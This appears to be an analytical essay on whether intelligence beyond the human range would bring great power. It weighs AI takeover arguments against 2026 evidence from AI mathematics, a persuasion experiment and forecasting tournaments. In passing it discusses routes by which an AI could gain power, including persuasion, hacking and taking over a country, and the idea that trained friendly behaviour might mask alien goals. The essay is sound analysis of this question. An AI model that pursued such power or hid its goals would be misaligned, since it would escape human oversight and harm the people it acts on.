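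Human power therefore seems to need both a mind that can learn and a large stock of knowledge worth learning. If each multiplies the effect of the other, we can't use the comparison with chimpanzees to estimate how much a further increase in individual intelligence would bring, because humans differ from chimpanzees in both.

The cultural explanation is less reassuring about AI than it first looks. Another reader of the essay argues that speech is a slow and unreliable way to pass on knowledge. A professor may spend years teaching a student who never gets as good as the professor, while engineers can copy a trained model in minutes and might one day merge two. The same reader adds that if a slightly less able ape could have built a civilisation, it would have done so before us, so we probably have a primitive version of the abilities required. This is a reasonable argument that greater ability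 is possible, but it doesn't show how much power that ability would bring.

Grace agrees that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing and sharing information. But she argues that a single AI twice as intelligent as any human wouldn't have technology twice as good as ours, because each individual adds almost nothing to the technology people share. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. A system somewhat better than one scientist would have to be about a hundred thousand times better still to match such a project alone.

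### Problems that numbers can't solve

This argument applies to work that many people can share. Grace mentions an exception in a note. Suppose that several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve one either. The first AI to do so would be ahead of the entire species, though only slightly better than the best human.

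A gradual improvement in ability can produce a threshold like this. If a proof has 40 steps and every step must be right, a solver who gets each step right 80% of the time completes the proof about once in 7,500 attempts. One who gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about once in eight. If a thousand of the weaker solvers each try once, working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about the same as the better solver's chance in a single attempt.

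| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 40 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.013% |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |

The calculation assumes that the weaker solvers can't help each other. If they could reliably spot one another's mistakes, having many of them would make up for much of their disadvantage in ability, which is roughly how science works. So the value of a small lead in ability depends on whether others can recognise a correct step.

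Within the human range, mathematical research seems to have a threshold. Most people could not contribute anything to an open problem in number theory, however long they tried. Forum critics of the village-idiot diagram treat this as evidence that the human range is wide. Others reply that the argument is circular, because even if the range were narrow, we could still pick tasks that only the best people can do.

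The reply is correct about the width of the range, but the tasks still help us examine premise 3. If most people are below the threshold for some valuable tasks, there may be others for which everybody is below the threshold. We might not even recognise those as possible. Open mathematical problems are an exception, since people can state them precisely and check an answer even when they can't find one.

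### Open problems in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is important (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

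The most controlled evidence comes from Epoch AI's set of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were unsolved in August. A human who solved any of the 68 could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed the test partly in response to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose costs and human help. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean.

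In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, at a total cost of more than $220,000. According to Burnham, Astra then solved five problems at least once. It succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at those five, and in none of 172 attempts at the others. This looks like a steep threshold, because a problem slightly beyond the model's ability defeated it however often it tried. (Some failures may have another cause. Astra had to translate its arguments into Lean, which can take far more work than finding them.)

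By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by someone. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly one in eleven.

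OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It had also repaired 14 others, which is normal in research mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model came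 up with them itself. If it did, the one-in-eleven success rate is hard to compare with anything else.

The best-checked of the famous results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann Hypothesis states that all the interesting zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to exclude a strip of any fixed width. The proof has a Lean version, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through it. Other results have been checked less satisfactorily. A study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, described in Hindustan Times, found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code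 probably contains a solution, but a different one.

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take eight years. The proof is a real example of something a person could understand in principle but nobody has time to.

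However, this isn't clear evidence that a machine has passed every human. Claude worked with Alpöge, who is a leading mathematician. On the same day, another mathematician announced a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shown to colleagues months earlier. Experts are still checking the draft. If it is correct, at least one person could reach the same result.

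These successes also bear on the claim that universal minds gain only from speed and resources. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI used a large group of agents that wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) in under four days. At three quarters of a word per token and 150 words a minute, a person would need about 5,400 working years to say as much. That success came from quantity, but the October results used far fewer tokens. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens for each, or two weeks to ten months of one person's working time at the same rate. Mathematicians had spent longer than that on many of these problems, so something other than the amount of thinking must have helped.

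The improvement may have come from broader knowledge rather than deeper reasoning. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. The quasi-Riemann paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A model that has read nearly the whole literature is well placed to find such combinations, and might do so without reasoning more deeply than the best human experts. A defender of premise 3 can accept this explanation, since outcomes kept improving above the human level whatever the cause. A critic can reply that these gains will end once the unnoticed combinations of known methods have been found.

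A plateau exactly at the level of the best mathematicians is now very unlikely, even if many of the October proofs turn out to be wrong. But mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check the answer. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Running a winning election campaign is more like planning a wedding than solving a mathematical problem.

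The gains from a proof are also hard to keep to oneself. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, says OpenAI's proof of a special case of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, has removed some technical difficulties from his research. He isn't sure anybody understands the proof yet, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports. This matches Grace's expectation that intellectual work by AI would mostly enter a common stock that people can use too. An owner who wanted a lasting advantage would have to keep the results secret. OpenAI is holding back a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, but says it will do so only until a committee of five physicists has decided what to do with it.

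## Can the reply be tested?

A critic may suspect that evidence about humans can support the narrow-range reply but never count against it. If a study finds that able people gain little power, defenders can answer that humans differ too little in ability for the study to matter, and if it finds that able people gain a lot, defenders can take this as a hint of what still greater ability would bring.

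### The charge of unfalsifiability

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would contradict it. Boaz Barak made a mild version of this charge against the reply when readers discussed the essay he wrote with Edelman. He wrote that an IQ of 140 may be little better than 120 for a chief executive, and that he couldn't rule out that something changes at an IQ of 1,000. But he saw no evidence for such a jump, whereas there is ample evidence that processing information helps with medium-term tasks.

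If the jump lies far above the most able human, data about people would look the same with or without it, as in the two imaginary countries in the previous section. Its absence from those data is therefore no argument against it. Barak has a stronger point if he means that a jump is an extra assumption, and defenders may need it more than they admit. In the imaginary town, at 1,000 kronor per IQ point, even a resident with an IQ of 1,000 would earn only 900,000 kronor a year more than an average one. Anyone who expects such a mind to take over a country has to assume that the line gets steeper, or that the mind can multiply its gains some other way, such as by copying itself.

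Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a much wider charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They attack Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mainly for its claim that AI trained by present methods will have preferences alien to ours. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the friendly behaviour of today's models as weak evidence, because developers trained the models to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could dismiss anybody's behaviour on those grounds. In their example, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

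Their charge is about what AI will want, while the narrow-range reply is about what it could achieve, but the standard they set is fair for both. They also give a reason to think defenders of the reply could meet that standard. They expect AI systems to pass through a long intermediate stage, and compare it to Microsoft's position, since nobody could easily shut Microsoft down but it can't easily take over the world either. If they are right, we will be able to see during that stage whether power grows with ability.

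### Answers to the charge

One defence is that the reply only denies that certain evidence is informative. Suppose someone puts a letter on bathroom scales that round to the nearest 100 grams, sees no change and concludes that the letter weighs almost nothing. A friend can object that the scales are too coarse without claiming anything about the letter's weight, so she doesn't have to provide a test of it.

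This defence works only for the modest form of the reply. The friend's claim about the scales can be tested, and so can the claim that human data are too coarse. If she adds that the letter weighs 40 grams, she needs evidence for that too. Restriction of range explains weak correlations but not flat slopes, so a defender can't use it against every unwelcome finding.

A reader of Barnett and colleagues defends arguments about AI risk more generally, saying that many have to rely on logic because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Logic is enough to show that an inference from human careers to superhuman AI is weak, but not to show how much power a superhuman AI would gain.

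Defenders can also answer that the opposite claim, that superhuman AI would pose no special danger, is just as hard to test in advance, because it concerns the same systems, which nobody has built. This is a fair response to a demand for proof, but the two claims differ in how they can be refuted. A single counterexample would refute the critics' claim that no level of intelligence brings enormous power, just as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". The defenders claim only that some level does, which is like saying "some swans are black", and a thousand white swans don't refute that. The critics' claim is therefore more falsifiable in this formal sense, but the counterexample would be an AI that had already taken power.

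The mathematician Olle Häggström warns against reading too much into such asymmetries. He uses "vulgopopperian" for people who invoke Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, to put the whole burden of proof on whichever hypothesis they dislike. Two of his colleagues in Gothenburg had dismissed the arguments for superintelligence by 2100 as showing a "mere logical possibility". Häggström replies that an equally stubborn opponent could assume superintelligence will arrive by 2100 until somebody proves there is a concrete obstacle. He thinks both hypotheses should face the same standard.

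Häggström was arguing about whether people will be able to build superintelligence, but his criticism applies equally to arguments about how powerful it would be. Barak's lack of evidence for a jump doesn't entitle anyone to assume there is none. By the same standard, those who defend the possibility of a jump must let evidence count against it.

A reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the related complaint that the book describes many routes to disaster, so anyone who rules one out still faces the others. If AI turned out to be bad at persuasion, defenders of the reply could likewise say that it would gain power through science or hacking instead. This is legitimate if the list of routes is finite and each failure lowers the overall chance that AI gains power. With five independent routes that each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%. If three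 of them are ruled out, it falls to 36%.

### When "this evidence says little" is a fair claim

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the charge more precise. For two competing hypotheses A and B,

odds of A after the evidence = odds of A before × (chance of the evidence if A is true / chance of the evidence if B is true)

Hypothesis A is that a mind far above the human range would gain great power, and hypothesis B is that it would gain little. We start by giving each a probability of 50%. The chances in the table are invented.

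| Observation | Chance if A is true | Chance if B is true | Ratio | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak returns to ability among humans | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Strong returns to ability among humans | 10% | 5% | 2 | 67% |
| Returns fall to zero within the top 1% of people in every country | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |
| AI far above the best humans on tests gains no more than they do | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 8% |

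Yudkowsky's argument that von Neumann would have been about equally impressive in either kind of world implies that the ratio in the first row is close to 1. If it is, weak returns among humans provide little evidence about superhuman AI, and a defender who points this out isn't being evasive.

The first two rows also show that a defender can legitimately gain more support from strong returns than they lose from weak ones. Weak returns were likely under both hypotheses, so finding them changes little, while strong returns would have been a surprise. The small, likely loss and the large, unlikely gain cancel out on average. But the loss can't be zero, because if weak returns were equally likely under A and B, strong returns would be too, and neither would be evidence. Someone who gives studies of ordinary executives no weight therefore can't cite a study of highly productive scientists as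 support.

Small losses also add up. Twenty independent findings like the one in the first row would lower the probability of A from 50% to about 25%, so a defender who dismisses each of them separately could end up ignoring a lot of evidence. (Twenty studies of Nordic incomes would not be independent, because one peculiarity of Nordic labour markets might explain them all.)

A defender can avoid all evidence by calling it weak in every row, or by deciding on the ratio only after learning the result. The third row shows that human data could count against the reply. Studies of the top percentile might have found returns falling to zero everywhere, and a defender who expected A to be true would then have had to become less confident in it. The strict charge, that no human evidence can count, is therefore false, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who would have explained away that result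 too.

The same rule applies to critics. If a critic would dismiss every AI success by saying that the task didn't require real power, then AI's failures can't support the critic's view either.

### What would count against the reply

As worded, premise 3 is only that returns *may* be as large outside the human range as inside it. We can refute it only with observations that would be very unlikely if returns continued outside that range.

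| Observation | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| On many open-ended tasks, AI becomes slightly better than the best humans and then stops improving, although developers keep adding computing power and data | There would be little ability to gain above the human range |
| AI's lead over people on tests keeps growing, but the money, votes or discoveries it brings its users do not | Extra ability would have stopped paying |
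| People turn out to be close to perfect at most tasks that bring power | The human range would cover most of the possible range, contrary to premise 1 |
| With exams hard enough to rank the ablest people, achievement stops rising with ability in many fields and countries | Returns would already have ended inside the human range |

A plateau on one task wouldn't be enough, since draughts has one and chess doesn't. The tasks should be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions has a maximum score regardless of how the world works. For the second row, we also have to measure the advantage in its own units, such as money. Otherwise, someone could make it grow or stay constant by renumbering the scale of ability, as in the two notations for scientific output.

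Each test also needs a deadline or a level of AI ability at which its result counts. Without one, a defender can always answer that AI isn't far enough above humans yet. Defenders have sometimes made predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky, for example, admitted that he had been wrong about how quickly AI would cross the human range. But statements about what an AI *can* do are not predictions that it will do so by a given time. One forum reader drew several such statements from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, including that an AI can get money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The reader thinks they have aged very well but calls them unfalsifiable, because even if AI had lacked charisma in 2025, that wouldn't have shown that a charismatic AI was impossible.

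### Two predictions from 2025

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more clearly testable prediction on the critics' side in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two tasks. One was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly against teams of people using simple automated tools. The other was persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, their newsletter at the time, quotes the passage.

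If this prediction were right, trained people would already be near the ceiling in two skills that obviously matter for power. It is a good test of premise 3 because a defender of the reply should expect AI to surpass trained people at both tasks, and then by a growing margin. The prediction could be more precise, since it puts no number on "meaningfully" and sets no end date.

### Persuasion

The most thorough test of AI persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the statement again. A typical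 conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy statements themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research.

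| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. (The 4.1 uses results from the second experiment only. By the same method, AI's lead over debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.)

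These data are an unusually direct example of what the narrow-range reply describes. The estimated spread in persuasiveness among the elite debaters was zero, so the researchers instead used the average spread across all groups, an SD of 0.7 points. AI's lead of 6.0 points was more than eight times that. Someone who studied only elite debaters would have wrongly concluded that nobody can be much more persuasive than anybody else. The spread is hard to measure with about 20 conversations per debater, but the highest estimate for any human persuader was still 4 points below AI.

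AI's advantage depended on length and speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, more claims went with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. A critic can say that the experiment found returns to speed and recall but none to deeper reasoning, though a defender can answer that speed and recall are among the abilities in which machines will be furthest outside the human range.

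In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that formerly raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Neither result quite tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Someone who changes their mind about a policy hasn't acted against their own interest, and someone who gives 21 pence to charity has acted against it only in a very weak sense. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low and that AI's persuasiveness may differ when people choose a candidate or make large donations. They add that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The experiment also disabled copy and paste and stopped human persuaders from typing while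 they waited. If volume is what matters, a debater with simple tools and a file of prepared facts might close much of the gap.

The effects also faded. When the researchers asked participants about the same policies five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero and left AI ahead by 1.5 points. When people from the fourth experiment made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either AI or the canvassers.

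The prediction about persuasion has not been refuted as worded, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025. The result is strong evidence against the broader idea that nothing could be more persuasive than trained people in a short text conversation. It is weak evidence that anyone could gain power this way, because a lead that shrinks to 1.5 points matters only to someone who can reach people often or in large numbers, which AI makes cheaper.

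### Forecasting

The best-controlled comparison in forecasting comes from a tournament that the platform Metaculus ran on events due between January and May 2026. Metaculus gave 99 of the questions to both the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, and ten professional forecasters, and combined each group's answers into a team forecast. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

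The professionals narrowly beat the bot team, which scored −1.25 on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so chance could easily explain the difference. In the second quarter of 2025, just after Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the bot team had scored −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

By September, AI had won a more public contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants, most of them human. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis from May, reports that in earlier Cups one simple bot run by Metaculus placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and another placed 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. In the summer 2026 Cup, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The runner-up, built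 by the British company Mantic, beat every human entrant. Inc. Russia reports that early in the Cup, Mantic's system gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance, when the average entrant gave him about 30%.

That is better, but one election can hardly show whether 40% was a better forecast than 30%, and the Cup is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Its questions range from data-centre laws to a Shakira song's place in the charts, so it isn't a test of geopolitical forecasting. It also ranks individuals, while Narayanan and Kapoor stressed teams. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The forecaster who wrote it works with the AI company Preseen and has an interest in AI's success, which makes his caution more credible.

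Other comparisons support the same conclusion as the Metaculus tournament. On ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions, the best human forecasters still led around March, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that AI had probably caught up.

As in persuasion, much of AI's strength is speed. Telling the Future says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, but that the AI's judgment is generally worse than a person's.

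Some developers also report large profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder who turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Profits are closer to power than tournament points are, but his is an extreme result among many bettors. In a fair game, the chance of multiplying a stake that much is at most about 1 in 55,000, so if 300,000 people tried, about five could succeed by luck. Hindustan Times ranks his return sixth in Kalshi's history. The company FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, had made a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 since June.

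To gain power from foresight, a system also has to forecast the effects of its own possible actions, and AI is less good at this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts interviewed there believe AI is still worse than the best human forecasters at such questions.

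The forecasting prediction was still correct in its strict form in spring 2026, because no team of bots had meaningfully outperformed a team of trained people. But it now depends heavily on the words "meaningfully" and "teams".

### The critics' response and the next test

Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their most important essays up to August 2026, and none of the titles is about either prediction. The list predates the Cup result. Their general position gives some idea of how they might answer. Narayanan tells Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that AI's effects on the world will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between its capabilities and those effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also warned that readers who came round to their view after GPT-5's disappointing launch might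 have misunderstood that view.

This is consistent, because someone who gives little weight to AI's capability failures can also give little weight to its successes. But critics can then raise the same objection to their broader view as they do to the narrow-range reply. If capability results don't count and the effects take decades, nothing in the next few years could refute that view. Their two predictions are valuable because they could be refuted.

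We would expect AI and trained people to forecast about equally well in 2026 whether AI were passing them on its way up or both were approaching a ceiling. Later tournaments can distinguish the two cases. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. If the bot team's score keeps rising well above zero, trained people were not near the ceiling. If it stays around zero in several tournaments while the underlying models keep improving at other things, AI will have reached a plateau where Narayanan and Kapoor expected one. The tournaments would have to be larger, though. The margin of error with 99 questions is 3.6 points, and it would take about 650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2 points.
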